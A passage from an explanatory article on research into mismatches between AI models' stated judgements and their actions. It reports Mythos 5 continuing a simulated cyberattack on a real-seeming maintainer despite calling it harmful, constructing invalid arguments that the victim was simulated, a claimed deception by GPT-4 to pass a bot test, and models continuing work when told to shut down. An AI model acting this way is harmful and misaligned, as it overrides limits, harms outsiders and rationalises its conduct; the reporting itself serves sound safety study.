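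With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but still attacked in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models.

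The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the mismatch between them doesn't show that the answers were lies. A learner driver can say in a theory test that drivers mustn't text at the wheel, and then do it a month later, without having lied in the test. She may simply not have thought about the danger on the road, as the test question had made her do. Something similar may have happened here. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

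They also found that the models argued badly when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use them. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion would have made the attack acceptable. They think the most likely cause is a bias towards completing the task. If so, Mythos 5 had something like a settled intention to finish the exercise. It could do harm without holding any view about the worth of human beings, and asking it whether people matter would probably have given no warning.

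The researchers then tried 100 other simulated scenarios with eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 0 to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would in a real system.

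Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted to complete an attack, but their written reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the limits. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse when an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 and other recent Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain why they behaved well.

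These experiments show that a model's answer about an act can be a poor guide to whether it will carry it out. All of them involved cybersecurity tasks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mismatch in more ordinary traits. They gave 12 language models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested the models' behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

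In people, these traits tend to go with certain kinds of behaviour. For example, people who report more self-control generally take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people; chance alone would give 50%.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but were hardly any more likely to give in to the user. This matters for alarming answers because users often assign a chatbot a role before they question it. A chatbot told to be a ruthless robot will probably describe itself as ruthless, but it may behave much as before. That prediction is uncertain, because the researchers tested only agreeable and self-controlled personas.

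One weakness of their comparison is that the expected links came from studies of people. An agreeable person may be more likely to give in to others, but a model that calls itself agreeable and politely sticks to its moral judgement hasn't contradicted itself. The results are fairly good evidence that human patterns don't carry over to these models, but weaker evidence that the models described themselves wrongly. The replay of the attack avoids this problem because it compared answers about a particular act with the act itself.

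The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern in 82% of cases, clearly above chance, so more capable models may describe themselves better. Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 experiment gives reason to doubt this, since newer models' very consistent preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of their essays.

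A model's words and conduct sometimes go together. The models that Betley and colleagues retrained on insecure code gave some hostile answers about humans, and they also wrote insecure code. The hostile answers didn't cause the bad code, since the same retraining produced both. They are still a good reason to check a model's conduct, because whatever produced them may also have changed how the model acts.

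### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the research on misbehaving AI models is too weak to support strong conclusions. They wrote the paper a year before the incident. They criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, and compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

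Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea. But her trainers had not worked out how often she might produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. He studied the recordings and concluded that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they wanted. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

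Anyone who collects chatbot transcripts can make both mistakes. "Water bird" is like the one striking reply that a user posts from an otherwise dull session, and the trainers' cues worked much like Hanson's question to Sophia about destroying humans. Summerfield and colleagues give a more recent example, the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind to get past a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model.

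Summerfield and colleagues also object that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they compare a model to an actor. They don't rule out scheming, but they want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, and to compare it with proper control conditions.

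The replay of the attack addresses much of this objection. The researchers counted the attacks, varied only what the model knew, and reported which models didn't attack. They did not ask Mythos 5 to play a villain. The original attempt also targeted a real person, so the behaviour wasn't confined to staged scenarios.

Other parts of the objection still apply. In the 100 scenarios, the models started with a description of their own failed attempts, which may have pushed them towards desperate measures. An equivalent of the dessert test would help, such as the same long task with a forbidden but harmless shortcut (looking up the solution, for example). If Mythos 5 took that shortcut as often as the harmful one, its problem would be a general disregard for limits rather than a particular readiness to hurt people.

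Järviniemi and colleagues also call the model's bad arguments "motivated reasoning", the sort of human term that Summerfield and colleagues distrust. The evidence for it comes largely from the models' own answers and written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to verify either. But the main result doesn't depend on the term. When the researchers added the facts about the maintainer, Mythos 5 changed its answers but kept attacking.
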